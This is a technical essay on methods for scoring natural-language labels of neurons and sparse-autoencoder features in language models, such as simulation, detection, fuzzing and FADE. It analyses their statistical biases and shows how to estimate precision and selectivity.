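Lee and colleagues provide further evidence that the scores track human judgement, at least on average. They scored labels from five explainer prompts by simulation, and five of the paper's authors rated the labels without knowing which prompt had produced them. When GPT-3.5 wrote the labels, the two methods ranked the prompts in nearly the same order. OpenAI's original prompt came last on both, with an average human rating of 3.5 out of 5, against 4.3 for the best prompt. When GPT-4 wrote the labels, neither method found clear differences. But the raters judged labels by the activations in OpenAI's online viewer, and people who mostly see strong activations can fail to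 notice that a label is too broad, as the scorer does.

The 2023 team also searched for directions, or weighted combinations of neurons, that were easier to label than single neurons. They started from a random direction, then alternated between writing a label for it and adjusting it so that its activity correlated better with the scorer's predictions. In layer 10, these directions had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, higher than about 98.5% of neurons. But the procedure chooses each direction to maximise the score, so a high score doesn't show that the model itself uses the direction.

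### Scoring SAE features

Bricken and colleagues adapted simulation to SAE features later in 2023, with Claude 2 as explainer and scorer. They pointed out that a sparse feature is inactive on most random text, so a top-and-random test mainly measures whether the scorer can tell large activations from zero. Their test had 60 short examples of nine tokens each, or 540 predictions per feature:

- 6 examples from the top of the feature's activation range
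- 24 examples from the rest of the range, two from each of 12 intervals
- 10 random examples
- 20 examples in which the feature's most strongly activating tokens appear in other contexts

The last group directly tests for labels that are too broad. For a feature that is active on "the" in texts about machine learning, these examples would contain "the" in other kinds of text. A label such as "the word 'the'" would produce many false alarms on them. For the "stop" feature, the examples would include uses of "stop" without "don't" or "won't".

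Claude predicted all 60 examples in a single response, repeating each token followed by a number from 0 to 9. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that separate prompts would have been better, but they wanted to save computation. If Claude gave the same prediction for every token, usually 0, they set the score to zero because the correlation was undefined.

They used Spearman's correlation, which replaces each value with its rank before applying Pearson's formula. In the ten-token example above, Spearman's correlation is 0.50 instead of 0.68, because a false alarm of 3 counts as much as one of 6 when no other prediction lies between them. In practice, the choice made little difference. Claude predicted feature activity significantly better than neuron activity on both measures.

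Bricken and colleagues also tested whether the labels could predict a feature's effects. They gave Claude 100 tokens, half random and half from those the feature promotes most, and asked which could plausibly come next after the feature was active. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, and guessing would give 50%.

Half of the 60 examples come from the feature's own activation range, so activating text is far more common in the test than in the corpus. Bricken and colleagues tried to correct for this by weighting the examples. They gave each random example a weight of 1, and each of the others a weight equal to the feature's activation frequency multiplied by the share of its activations in the relevant interval. For a feature active on one token in 10,000, the ten random examples together have at least 2,000 times the combined weight of the other 50.

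Many features then had scores close to zero. The weighted score also favoured labels that were too narrow, since a scorer could do well by almost always predicting 0, and even a low rate of false alarms reduced the score severely. It is reasonable to use these weights to correct for how the researchers chose the examples, but ten random examples contain only 90 tokens, on which most features are never active. A reliable weighted score would need far more random text.

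### Players against GPT-4

Neuronpedia's labelling game used simulation scores to decide whether a player had beaten GPT-4. During the game's beta period, players wrote more than 3,000 labels, and over half of them scored higher than GPT-4's. The game's scorer used the 20 passages that activated a neuron most strongly and no random passages. A label could still produce false alarms on the other tokens in those passages, but the scorer didn't test whether it also fitted ordinary text.

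Neuronpedia lists cases in which the wrong label scored highest. In each case, the label described the token that most activated the neuron but left out its context. One neuron in GPT-2 Small activated on the token "she" only when it was part of the word "shelled". GPT-4's label, "female pronouns and related phrases", scored higher than a player's more accurate one. For another neuron, "the words 'chapter' and 'on'" scored higher than a label about the structure of written media. A third neuron responded to phrases about spending a portion of one's time, but its top label was "time".

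Players noticed this too. In comments on Neuronpedia, one complained that an incorrect GPT label scored more points, and another described trying different wordings to see which would score better. Seeing the score and trying again gives players an advantage unrelated to understanding the neuron. The results show that people could often write labels that predicted strong activations better than GPT-4's did, but not that over half of the players' labels were more accurate.

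### Testing labels with high scores

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested the highest-scoring labels in OpenAI's catalog, randomly choosing 300 of the roughly 1,700 with a score of at least 0.8. They treated each label as a claim that the neuron's activation is above zero on all the text the label refers to and on no other text.

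They built two sets of test sentences for each label:

1. To find text that fits the label but leaves the neuron inactive, they asked GPT-3.5 for 20 words or phrases that fit the label and put each one into a sentence. They then checked whether the neuron was active on it.
2. To find text that activates the neuron but doesn't fit the label, they searched a large corpus for words and phrases on which the neuron was active. They then asked GPT-3.5 whether each one fitted the label.

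The researchers checked the sentences by hand and found that more than 95% were valid. Most mistakes involved spelling, which GPT-3.5 handles badly because it processes tokens instead of letters. For labels about spelling, they used a program to identify which strings fit the label. They also removed incorrect and ambiguous sentences.

On average, the labels had a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50, meaning that the neurons were inactive on 36% of the test strings that fitted their labels, and half of the strings that activated them did not fit. The average F1 score, calculated as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), was 0.56. When the researchers paired labels with neurons at random, it was 0.00.

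The individual mistakes are often surprising. A neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not "Thursday", and also in a sentence about Philadelphia. A neuron labelled as responding to four-digit years was active on "1959" but not "2003". Another, whose label mentioned reflexive pronouns, was active on "themselves" but not "herself".

Within this group, a higher simulation score did not mean a better label, as the correlation between simulation scores and F1 scores was −0.1. But all 300 labels had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1, and correlations across such a narrow range are usually weak, so the result doesn't rule out that labels scoring 0.8 are better than labels scoring 0.2.

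Huang and colleagues explain how a label can score well and still be wrong. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" but its label is "year 2000 and 2001". If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that at least one of five random passages contains it is about 0.5%. The label would almost always get a perfect score, although its precision would be 0.50 on a test that used both years equally often.

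A group of neurons might represent a property better than any one of them. To test this, the researchers trained a simple classifier that used the activations of neurons with similar labels to predict whether a label applied. Its F1 score rose from 0.60 with one neuron to 0.73 with 16. With randomly chosen neurons, the score rose more, from 0.29 to 0.69, so choosing 16 neurons by their labels improved it by only 0.04.

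Huang and colleagues also replaced neurons' activations with their values on other inputs. On most tasks, the neurons they chose by label affected the model's output about as much as randomly chosen neurons did.

The precision of 0.64 weights every test phrase equally, regardless of how often it appears in ordinary text. A neuron that is active on the most common days or years and inactive on rare ones would have a higher precision on the corpus than on the test phrases. The results also depend on how GPT-3.5 interpreted each label. More than 30% of the labels in OpenAI's catalog contain the phrase "related to", and Huang and colleagues ask whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers all Italian food or only pizza ingredients.

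One could defend the original scores by arguing that they were never meant to support a claim about all of a neuron's activity, since OpenAI described even the best labels as covering only "top-activating behavior". Huang and colleagues quote this wording, but they count every activation above zero. Some of the strings that activated a neuron but did not fit its label may therefore have produced only weak activations, which the label was not meant to describe.

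This is a reasonable defence of the method, but it doesn't explain why so many strings that fit a label fail to activate the neuron at all. If the score covers only strong activations, a high score also gives readers little reason to trust the label when the neuron is weakly active. OpenAI's wording doesn't specify how strong an activation must be for readers to rely on the label.

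## Detection, fuzzing and related scores

In simulation, the scorer must predict the feature's activation at every token, which is slow and expensive. Paulo and colleagues use simpler tests. They treat a label as a classifier that sorts passages into those that fit it and those that don't, and check how well this sorting matches the feature's activity.

Their main reason is that features are sparse. They argue that a predictor with only two values, zero and the feature's average nonzero activation, could account for most of the variance in its activity. Let a be the activation frequency, and let m and s be the average and standard deviation of the nonzero activations. If the predictor always knows whether the feature is active, it explains this share of the variance:

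(1 − a)m² / [(1 − a)m² + s²]

For a rare feature, a is close to zero, so the share is close to m² / (m² + s²). The share is 80% if the standard deviation is half the average, and 50% if the two are equal. The argument is therefore good for features whose activations are similar in strength, but weaker for features with many weak activations and a few very strong ones.

Paulo and colleagues also object that simulation concentrates on activating text, which they estimate makes up less than 0.01% of the relevant contexts for a feature. A label should also help the scorer identify the contexts where the feature doesn't activate.

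### Detection

In detection, the scorer receives a label and five passages in random order, with no tokens marked. It outputs 1 for each passage that it predicts will activate the feature and 0 for the others. One of the worked examples in the prompt has a label about positions in American football, "specifically the tight end position". The right answer is 1 for a passage about the tight end Rob Gronkowski and 0 for one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*.

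Paulo and colleagues use the 200 passages per label described earlier, half spread evenly across the activation distribution and half random passages on which the feature is inactive. The score is the share of correct answers. EleutherAI's first version, from 2024, used 50 activating passages and 20 random ones. A scorer that always answered 1 would be right about 71% of these, so EleutherAI used balanced accuracy instead:

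balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of activating passages accepted + share of inactive passages rejected)

This gives the same scorer 0.5. With 100 passages of each kind, balanced accuracy and ordinary accuracy are equal.

SAE features score clearly higher than neurons on detection. In Llama 3.1 8B, the median score was 0.83 for the features of one SAE and 0.53 for neurons. In Gemma 2 9B, it was 0.74 for an SAE with 131,000 features, 0.70 for one with 16,000, and 0.59 for neurons. To make the neurons sparser, the researchers counted only the 32 most active ones at each token. The scorer model also affects the scores. On the same labels, the median was 0.70 with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.74 with the 70-billion-parameter version.

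### Fuzzing

In fuzzing, double angle brackets mark some tokens in each passage, and the scorer answers 1 only if every marked token fits the label. EleutherAI's version draws 70 activating passages, seven from each tenth of the distribution. Five of each seven have marks on the tokens that activated the feature, and the other two have marks on randomly chosen inactive tokens. The number of wrong marks equals the average number of marked tokens per passage, so the scorer can't identify the incorrectly marked passages by counting marks.

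The two tests can give very different results for the same label. Take the feature from the previous section that is active on "the" in texts about machine learning, and imagine a scorer that applies every label perfectly. If "the" makes up 5% of tokens, a random passage of 32 tokens contains it with a probability of 1 − 0.95³², or 81%. Assuming that none of the random passages are about machine learning, three possible labels would score as follows:

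| Label | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|
| "the" in texts about machine learning | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| the word "the" | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| texts about machine learning | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The label "the word 'the'" gives the right token but leaves out the context. In detection, it fits all 100 activating passages but also about 81 of the 100 random ones, so the scorer is right 119 times out of 200. In fuzzing, the scorer accepts marks on "the" and rejects marks on other words, and the test doesn't include "the" in any other kind of text. The label "texts about machine learning" gives the context but leaves out the token. It fits every passage in the fuzzing test, so it doesn't help the scorer tell right marks from wrong ones.

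Detection exposes the missing context only because "the" is so common. If the feature were active on a rare word in certain contexts, a label naming only the word would pass both tests, because few random passages would contain that word.

Paulo and colleagues describe a feature in Gemma 2 9B whose label, about verbs that "link a subject to additional information", scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, which is worse than guessing. The feature is active on words such as "is needed" in an explanation of software. The scorer recognised these words when they were marked. Without the marks, it rejected passages that activate the feature and accepted others that don't, including one with the phrase "is better in the long run".

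Some of the disagreement may come from the prompts, whose worked examples apply the same football label differently. In the detection example, the correct answer for a passage about a defensive end is that it doesn't match the label. In the fuzzing example, marks on "running backs" and on the "end" of "Defensive end" count as correct.

Fuzzing can also be too hard for the scorer. In EleutherAI's early tests, which mostly used Llama 3 70B, the scorer failed badly on wrongly marked passages, even though the wrong marks were on random tokens. The score then depends mostly on whether the scorer accepts the correct marks.

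### Surprisal and embedding scores

Surprisal and embedding scoring give each passage a number instead of a yes-or-no answer. The number should be higher if the passage activates the feature. The explanation's score is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a random activating passage gets a higher number than a random inactive one. Random guessing would again score 0.5.

For surprisal, the number is the information value of the label for passage x:

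v(x) = log p(x | label) − log p(x | default label)

Here p is the probability that a language model gives to the passage after reading the label, and the default label is "Various unrelated sentences". A good label should make activating passages easier to predict. For the embedding score, a small model turns the passage and a search request containing the label into lists of numbers, e and q, that represent their meanings. The number is the cosine similarity between them:

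c(x) = (q · e) / (‖q‖ ‖e‖)

Paulo and colleagues used an embedding model with 400 million parameters. A model with 7 billion did not improve the scores significantly.

Some researchers also report detection and fuzzing scores as an area under the curve. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* does this, and its detection test compares only the strongest activating passages with random ones. Its detection scores are therefore not directly comparable with those of Paulo and colleagues, whose passages include weak activations.

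### Cost and agreement

Paulo and colleagues estimated what it would cost to score labels for 100,000 features, using 100 passages per feature:

| Score | Llama 3.1 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all at once | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | $18,700 | $219,100 |

The all-at-once price for Claude is hypothetical because that variant requires probabilities that the model's provider does not release. Embedding scores would cost about $50. The same researchers estimate that writing the labels costs about $20 per 100,000 features, so checking them by detection costs about 30 times as much as writing them.

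To see whether the cheaper scores agree with simulation and with each other, the researchers applied all five to 800 labels from four layers of Gemma 2 9B. The Spearman correlations were:

| | Detection | Simulation | Embedding | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Detection | | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Simulation | | | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Embedding | | | | 0.79 |

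Fuzzing and simulation scores agree fairly well because both test whether a label picks out the right tokens, whereas detection, embedding and surprisal test whether it picks out the right passages. Scores of the same kind can still differ for a particular feature. For example, a label about web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. The scorer could tell marked links from other marked text, but could not predict which parts of a link would activate the feature.

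A label about logical operators and conjunctions scored 0.73 on simulation but only 0.43 on embedding. The simulation scorer correctly predicted that the feature would activate on "plus" in a sentence about installation costs. That sentence's embedding is not close to the label's because the sentence is not about conjunctions.

Paulo and colleagues also asked people to rate how well 81 labels described 700 contexts, with at least five contexts per label. Ratings ranged from 1, for a label unrelated to the text, to 4, for one that describes the activation of the tokens. The Spearman correlations between each scoring method's scores and the average human ratings were 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation, 0.59 for detection, 0.34 for surprisal and 0.32 for embedding.

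With 81 labels, a correlation of 0.69 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.55 to 0.79, so fuzzing's lead over simulation and detection could be due to chance. The ratings are also a limited standard. The wording of the scale suggests that people mostly judged text on which the feature was active, where a label that is too broad can earn the top rating.

### Choosing the negatives

Negatives are test passages that a good label should not match. Random passages are the easiest negatives to collect and to rule out. As Paulo and colleagues acknowledge, random passages are so varied that they seldom contain the token that activates the feature, so they can't show whether the feature responds to that token everywhere or only in certain contexts. This problem gets worse as SAEs grow and their features become more specific.

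The "stop" feature, active only after "don't" or "won't", shows how the choice affects the score. Suppose that a related feature is active on "quit" after the same words. A perfect scorer would get these detection scores, with equal numbers of positives and negatives:

| Label | Random passages | Other uses of "stop" | "Quit" after "don't" or "won't" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
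| refusing to stop or quit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Random passages don't distinguish between the labels. A test needs two kinds of hard negative: similar-looking passages to catch the label that ignores context, and passages from the related feature to catch the label that covers too many words.

Researchers can find similar-looking text by searching the corpus, as Bricken and colleagues did for tokens that strongly activate a feature. They could also edit activating passages, and EleutherAI suggests either replacing the activating tokens with synonyms that leave the feature inactive or having a model rewrite the surrounding words. Researchers would have to run each edited passage through the original model to check that the feature is inactive.

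EleutherAI identified related features by the high cosine similarity of their decoder directions. But related features are often active on the same passage, so a passage meant as a negative example is then a positive one. EleutherAI had not fully dealt with this overlap and left the results in an appendix. Paulo and colleagues cite other work in which a significant share of labels could not distinguish between features with very similar directions.

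Generation scoring is another way to look for overly broad labels. A language model writes ten passages to fit the label, and the score is the number that activate the feature. When EleutherAI tried this on 300 labels for GPT-2 features, a significant share of the labels produced no activating passages. The model may have written unsuitable passages in some cases, but a label that omits a context the feature requires would have the same effect. The method can also miss labels that are too narrow. If a feature activates on "stop" after either "don't" or "won't", but its label mentions only "don't", every generated passage would activate the feature and the test would not reveal the omission.

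Hard negatives reveal a label's faults but exaggerate how often those faults matter. Other uses of "stop" make up half of the passages in one of the tests above but occur only 900 times in the hypothetical corpus of 10 million tokens.

### Anthropic's specificity rubric

Anthropic used a rubric with no negatives to check labels for a much larger model. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet. They then had Claude 3 Opus rate how well a label fits activating text:

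| Rating | Relation between label and text |
|---|---|
| 0 | Irrelevant to the whole context |
| 1 | Related to the context, but only vaguely or not near the marked text |
| 2 | Loosely related to the marked text, or related to the context near it |
| 3 | Cleanly identifies the marked text |

"Scaling Monosemanticity" applied a rubric to about 1,000 activations of each of four features, chosen because they were easy to interpret: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. The paper calls the property it scored specificity, as Bricken and colleagues do, but it is closer to a graded form of recall.

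Claude 3 Opus rated all the strongly activating text as highly consistent with the labels, but its ratings fell as activations weakened. The bridge feature, for example, was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks. Templeton and colleagues suggest that the model might use activation strength to represent confidence, that the SAE might separate features imperfectly, or that the labels might be slightly wrong.

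*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that naming a feature after its strongest examples creates false confidence, because most of the time that the Golden Gate Bridge feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. In the original paper, Templeton and colleagues expect very weak activations to mean little and note that the largest ones affect the model's behaviour most. Both points are reasonable. The name is reliable above some threshold, but a reader who treats any nonzero activation as a sign of the bridge will usually be wrong.

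Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they had trouble measuring how reliably a feature activates on text that fits its label, because such text is hard to generate without bias. As a basic check, they took the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. The bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature in every language they tested. They also rated randomly chosen features and found them significantly more specific than neurons in the preceding layer, so the rubric's good results extend beyond the four examples.

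### SAEBench's automated score

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a standard set of tests for comparing SAEs, includes a version of detection. The test covers 1,000 features of an SAE and uses 2 million tokens from the Pile. For each feature, GPT-4o mini reads the label and 14 passages: the two that activated the feature most strongly, two sampled in proportion to activation strength, and ten random ones. The score is the share of passages it classifies correctly.

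If the feature is inactive on the random passages, a scorer that always answered "no" would be right about ten of the 14 passages, a score of 0.71. This makes typical scores look better than they are. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports an average score of 0.839 over five runs on a Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 features, or 11.7 correct answers out of 14. If the scorer rejected all ten random passages, it recognised only 44% of the activating ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.72. If it wrongly accepted an average of one random passage per feature, it recognised 69% of the activating ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.79. A score of 0.839 on SAEBench could therefore represent slightly worse or somewhat better performance than the median detection score of 0.74 that Paulo and colleagues found.

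SAEBench's score is meant for comparing whole SAEs, but Karvonen and colleagues note that automated scores often distinguish poorly between SAE designs. A higher score is also a weak predictor of how well an SAE's features can steer a model's output. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) found a rank correlation of only about 0.30 between interpretability and steering performance across 90 SAEs.

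### Clarity, responsiveness and purity

*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses separate measures for different faults in a label. Three of the measures concern the text that activates a feature, and a fourth, faithfulness, concerns the effects of changing the feature's activation.

For clarity, a language model writes texts that fit the label, and the researchers compare the feature's activations on these with its activations on random texts from the corpus:

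clarity = |2 × P(generated text activates the feature more than random text) − 1|

The probability in the formula is an AUROC, so a score of 0 means chance and 1 means perfect separation. Because the formula takes the absolute value, a label can also score high when the neuron's activation falls in the presence of the labelled property.

Responsiveness and purity use natural text. The researchers sample texts from the top of the feature's activation range and from lower down, and GPT-4o mini rates each one 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly it fits the label. They discard the texts rated 1 and calculate responsiveness by applying the clarity formula to the rest, comparing texts rated 2 with texts rated 0.

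Purity is average precision, a measure from research on search engines, applied to texts ranked by activation. For each text that fits the label, the calculation takes the share of texts ranked at or above it that also fit. Purity is the average of these shares. Each share is the label's recall if "active" means having at least that text's activation.

Suppose six texts, ranked from strongest to weakest activation, are fit, fit, non-fit, fit, non-fit, non-fit. A fitting text has the higher activation in eight of the nine possible pairs, so responsiveness is 2 × 8/9 − 1, or 0.78. Purity is (1 + 1 + 3/4) / 3, or 0.92. If researchers replace each non-fitting text with ten that have the same activation, responsiveness stays the same, but purity falls to (1 + 1 + 3/13) / 3, or 0.74. Purity therefore depends on how many non-fitting texts they include, even if the feature responds to each kind of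 text in the same way.

Puri and colleagues applied the measures to 1,000 random features from one layer of each of two Gemma Scope SAEs. They compared Neuronpedia's labels with labels from their own prompt, which they had refined with the help of these measures:

| Labels | Features in SAE | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia | 16,000 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Neuronpedia | 65,000 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
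| Puri and colleagues | 16,000 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Puri and colleagues | 65,000 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

A purity of 0.60 is much better than chance. If activation had nothing to do with the labels, purity would be roughly 0.075, because clear fits made up only 7.5% of the texts that GPT-4o rated 0 or 2 against Neuronpedia's labels.

Clarity is the lowest of the three scores in every row, and one example suggests why. A feature that responds to the idiom "under one's belt" had the label "belt". The label scored high on responsiveness and purity because the texts that strongly activated the feature contained the word, but low on clarity because a model asked to write about belts will mostly write about clothing.

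Clarity also falls most as the SAE grows, whereas Paulo and colleagues found higher detection scores for their larger SAE. The studies used different models, but the results are compatible. A larger SAE tends to have more specific features, which an explainer can easily label too broadly. Random negatives rarely reveal this mistake, but generated texts often do.

Puri and colleagues also checked the labels that Choi and colleagues wrote for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The tenth of labels with the highest simulation scores did only slightly better on clarity and responsiveness than the rest of the sample, and worse on purity. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which describes features in a structured language instead of ordinary sentences, uses all four FADE measures.

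### Which contexts each score samples

The scores sample the four cells of the two-by-two table very unevenly:

| Score | Active, label fits | Active, label doesn't fit | Inactive, label fits | Inactive, label doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, surprisal, embedding | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Yes |
| Fuzzing (EleutherAI's version) | Yes | Yes | Only tokens in activating passages | Only tokens in activating passages |
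| Specificity rubric | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| SAEBench | Mostly strong activations | Mostly strong activations | Rarely | Yes |
| Generation scoring | Generated text | No | Generated text | No |
| Clarity | Mostly generated text | Rarely | Mostly generated text | Yes |
| Responsiveness, purity | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Yes |

A detection test will rarely include inactive contexts that fit the label if the label fits little of the corpus and the researchers have not added hard negatives. The label of the hypothetical feature in the first section fits 0.42% of inactive contexts, so about two-thirds of tests with 100 random inactive contexts would include none that fit.

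## What a score says about selectivity

A detection score averages two rates, neither of which is selectivity, the rate at which the feature is active when the label applies. Researchers can still work out selectivity from a detection test if they keep the two rates separate and also know the feature's activation frequency, which the test doesn't provide.

### Converting a detection test

Suppose, for now, that the scorer applies every label perfectly. If researchers draw the activating passages at random from all those on which the feature is active, the share that fits the label is an estimate of the label's recall, r. If they draw the negatives at random from all the other passages, the share that fits is an estimate of a second rate:

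q = P(label applies | feature inactive)

The researchers choose how many passages of each kind to include, so the test gives no information about how common activity is. That figure, a, has to come from the corpus. The label's base rate b then has two parts, the fitting contexts where the feature is active and those where it is inactive:

b = r × a + q × (1 − a)

The formulas given earlier for catalog pages then give a precision of r × a / b and a selectivity of r / (1 − r) divided by b / (1 − b).

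For the hypothetical feature in the first section, r is 0.80, q is 4,200 / 999,000, or about 0.0042, and a is 0.001. The base rate is 0.0008 + 0.0042 = 0.005, the precision is 0.16, and the selectivity is about 796. These values match the full table.

The activation frequency must use the same unit of text as the test. Catalogs give the share of tokens at which a feature is active, but a detection test classifies whole passages. A feature that is active at one token in 10,000 could be active in as many as one in 313 passages of 32 tokens.

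Selectivity concerns reverse inference, from activity to the label, and the factor for that inference is 796. Dividing r by q gives the factor for the opposite inference, which is 190. That is how many times the odds of activity are multiplied once someone knows that the label applies.

Researchers can also overestimate precision by calculating it from the test passages alone. With 100 passages of each kind, a perfect scorer would accept 80 positives and, on average, 0.42 negatives, so about 99.5% of the passages that fit the label would activate the feature, compared with 16% in the corpus. Using an equal split amounts to assuming that the feature is active half the time, much as using Neurosynth's fixed prior amounts to assuming that half of all studies concern pain.

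### A label that is ten times broader

Suppose the explainer had written a broader label for the same feature. It applies in 50,000 contexts instead of 5,000, and the overlap with the feature's activity is still 800:

| | Original label | Broader label |
|---|---|---|
| Contexts that fit | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Recall, r | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| q | 0.0042 | 0.049 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Precision | 0.16 | 0.016 |
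| Selectivity | 796 | 76 |

Precision and selectivity fall by a factor of about ten, while balanced accuracy falls by only 0.02. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of inactive contexts that the label excludes. That share drops from 99.6% to 95.1%, and averaging it with recall halves the difference. Oikarinen and colleagues likewise found in their tests of evaluation metrics that balanced accuracy stops distinguishing a correct label from an overly broad one when activity is rare.

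The difference in scores is also small compared with chance variation. In a test with 100 positives and 100 negatives, chance variation in how many positives fit the label moves the score by about 0.02 in either direction. If researchers tested the two labels on separate samples, the broader one would get the higher score about one time in five. On the same sample, a perfect scorer would almost always score the original label higher, because about five of the 100 negatives would fit the broader label and usually none would fit the original. A detection test can therefore help researchers choose between two labels for one feature, but its scores are a poor guide to which of two features is more selective.

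Selectivity remains very uncertain even when no random negative fits the label. If none of 100 fits, q could still be as high as 3% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). With the recall and activation frequency above, selectivity could then be anywhere from about 130 to 5,000, and precision anywhere from 0.03 to 1. These wide ranges are consistent with EleutherAI's description of random counterexamples as a weak signal for precision.

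Rarer features need even more negatives. If a feature is active in 0.01% of contexts, a label with a recall of 0.80 has a precision of 0.5 only if it fits about one inactive context in 12,500.

For the more common hypothetical feature, a test would need about 6,000 random negatives to estimate q with a standard error of 20%. At the price Paulo and colleagues give for detection with Llama 3.1 70B, scoring that many for each of 100,000 features would cost about $35,000, compared with $588 for the usual 100 passages per feature.

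### When tests favour strong activations

The positives give an unbiased estimate of recall only if every activating context is equally likely to be selected. Paulo and colleagues meet this condition by taking ten passages from each tenth of the activation distribution, since each tenth contains the same number of contexts. Many other tests, including SAEBench's, oversample strong activations.

To see the effect, divide the hypothetical feature's 1,000 activating contexts by strength:

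| Activation | Contexts | Label fits | Share that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 600 | 420 | 0.70 |
| Medium | 300 | 282 | 0.94 |
| Strong | 100 | 98 | 0.98 |
| All | 1,000 | 800 | 0.80 |

A test with equal numbers from each band would give a recall of 0.87, and a test with only strong activations would give 0.98. These modest errors in recall produce large errors in selectivity, which depends on the odds r / (1 − r) and so rises steeply as r approaches 1. With the base rate held at 0.005, selectivity would be about 1,370 for a recall of 0.87 and about 9,750 for a recall of 0.98, compared with the correct figure of 796.

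The remedy is to weight each band's result by its share w of all activating contexts:

r = Σ wₖ rₖ = 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.94 + 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.80

Finding the weights takes very little compute because they depend only on the feature's activations, not on the scorer. But reweighting can't make up for a band that the test left out. If nobody checks weak activations against the label, that band has no r to weight.

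The figure of 9,750 is the feature's selectivity when only activations in the top band are counted. Quoting it for all activations above zero is a mistake.

### Moving to other text

Recall depends on the corpus as well as on the feature and its label. Suppose researchers apply the hypothetical feature to text where the labelled property occurs in one context in 10,000 instead of one in 200. If the selectivity is still 796, the posterior odds are 796 / 9,999, or about 0.08, so the probability that the label applies when the feature is active falls from 0.80 to 0.07.

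A million contexts of the new text include 100 that fit the label, and the feature is active in 16 of them. It is also active in about 201 of the other 999,900, nearly the same number as before. False alarms now outnumber correct detections by more than 12 to 1, although the feature's activation rate in each kind of context has not changed. If the property were 50 times more common than in the original text, the probability that an active context fits the label would be above 0.99.

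The Arabic-script feature that Bricken and colleagues studied shows how much activation strength matters here. The last column of this table assumes the same selectivity in text where Arabic is 50 times rarer than in the training text:

| Activation | Arabic share of active tokens, training text | Selectivity | Arabic share, rarer text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barely active | 25% | about 260 | 0.7% |
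| Any | 81% | about 3,300 | 8% |
| Above 5 | 98% | about 38,000 | 49% |

Even strong activity would then be no better than a coin toss. Someone who wants to use a feature to detect a rare kind of request in ordinary conversations has the same problem, even if the feature's label scores well on general text.

Selectivity can also change with the mix of contexts that don't fit the label, because its denominator depends on them, as it does for brain regions. Suppose that 150 of the hypothetical feature's 200 false alarms come from computer code, which makes up a tenth of those contexts. The feature's selectivity would be about 106 in text that consists only of code and about 2,870 in text without any code. If the label applied to one context in 10,000, the chance that it applied when the feature was active would be 1% in the code and 22% in the text without code.

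The numerator can change too. The feature is active in 16% of the contexts that fit its label, but that 16% may all be of one kind. If the label is "requests for medical advice" and the feature responds only to questions about medicines, then in a collection of questions about injuries, many contexts would fit the label but the feature would be active in none of them. Selectivity measured on one collection of text applies to another only if the two contain a similar mix of fitting contexts and a similar mix of other contexts.

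Researchers with access to the new text don't have to rely on this assumption. They can run the model on the text, take a random sample of the contexts where the feature is active, and count how many fit the label. The share that fits is a direct estimate of the new posterior, and 100 contexts are enough for a useful estimate unless that share is very small.

### Correcting for the scorer's mistakes

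Real scorers make mistakes, and when a label rarely applies, even a few can dominate the results. Let t be the share of fitting contexts that the scorer accepts, and e the share of non-fitting contexts that it wrongly accepts. If the true recall is r, the scorer will accept this share of the positives:

R = t × r + e × (1 − r)

Solving for r gives the correction:

r = (R − e) / (t − e)

The same formula turns Q, the share of negatives that the scorer accepts, into q. Epidemiologists use this correction to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

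Suppose the scorer accepts 90% of fitting contexts and 5% of the others. For the original label, the uncorrected figures would be far off:

| | True value | Calculated from the scorer's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| q | 0.0042 | 0.054 |
| Precision | 0.16 | 0.013 |
| Selectivity | 796 | 47 |

The estimate of recall is slightly too low, but the estimate of q is almost 13 times the true value, because about 93% of the negatives that the scorer accepts are accepted by mistake. The correction recovers both true values, giving (0.73 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 0.80 for recall and (0.0536 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 0.0042 for q.

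The correction for q is sensitive to small errors in e because it subtracts two nearly equal numbers. If the researchers estimated e as 0.045 instead of 0.05, they would get a q of 0.010, more than twice the true value, and an estimate of 0.055 would make q negative. Estimating e to within 0.001 would take about 47,500 contexts that people had checked. The formula also assumes that the scorer makes mistakes at the same rates on active and inactive contexts. This may fail if the feature's false alarms resemble text that fits the label, since the scorer is then likely to misjudge the same passages.

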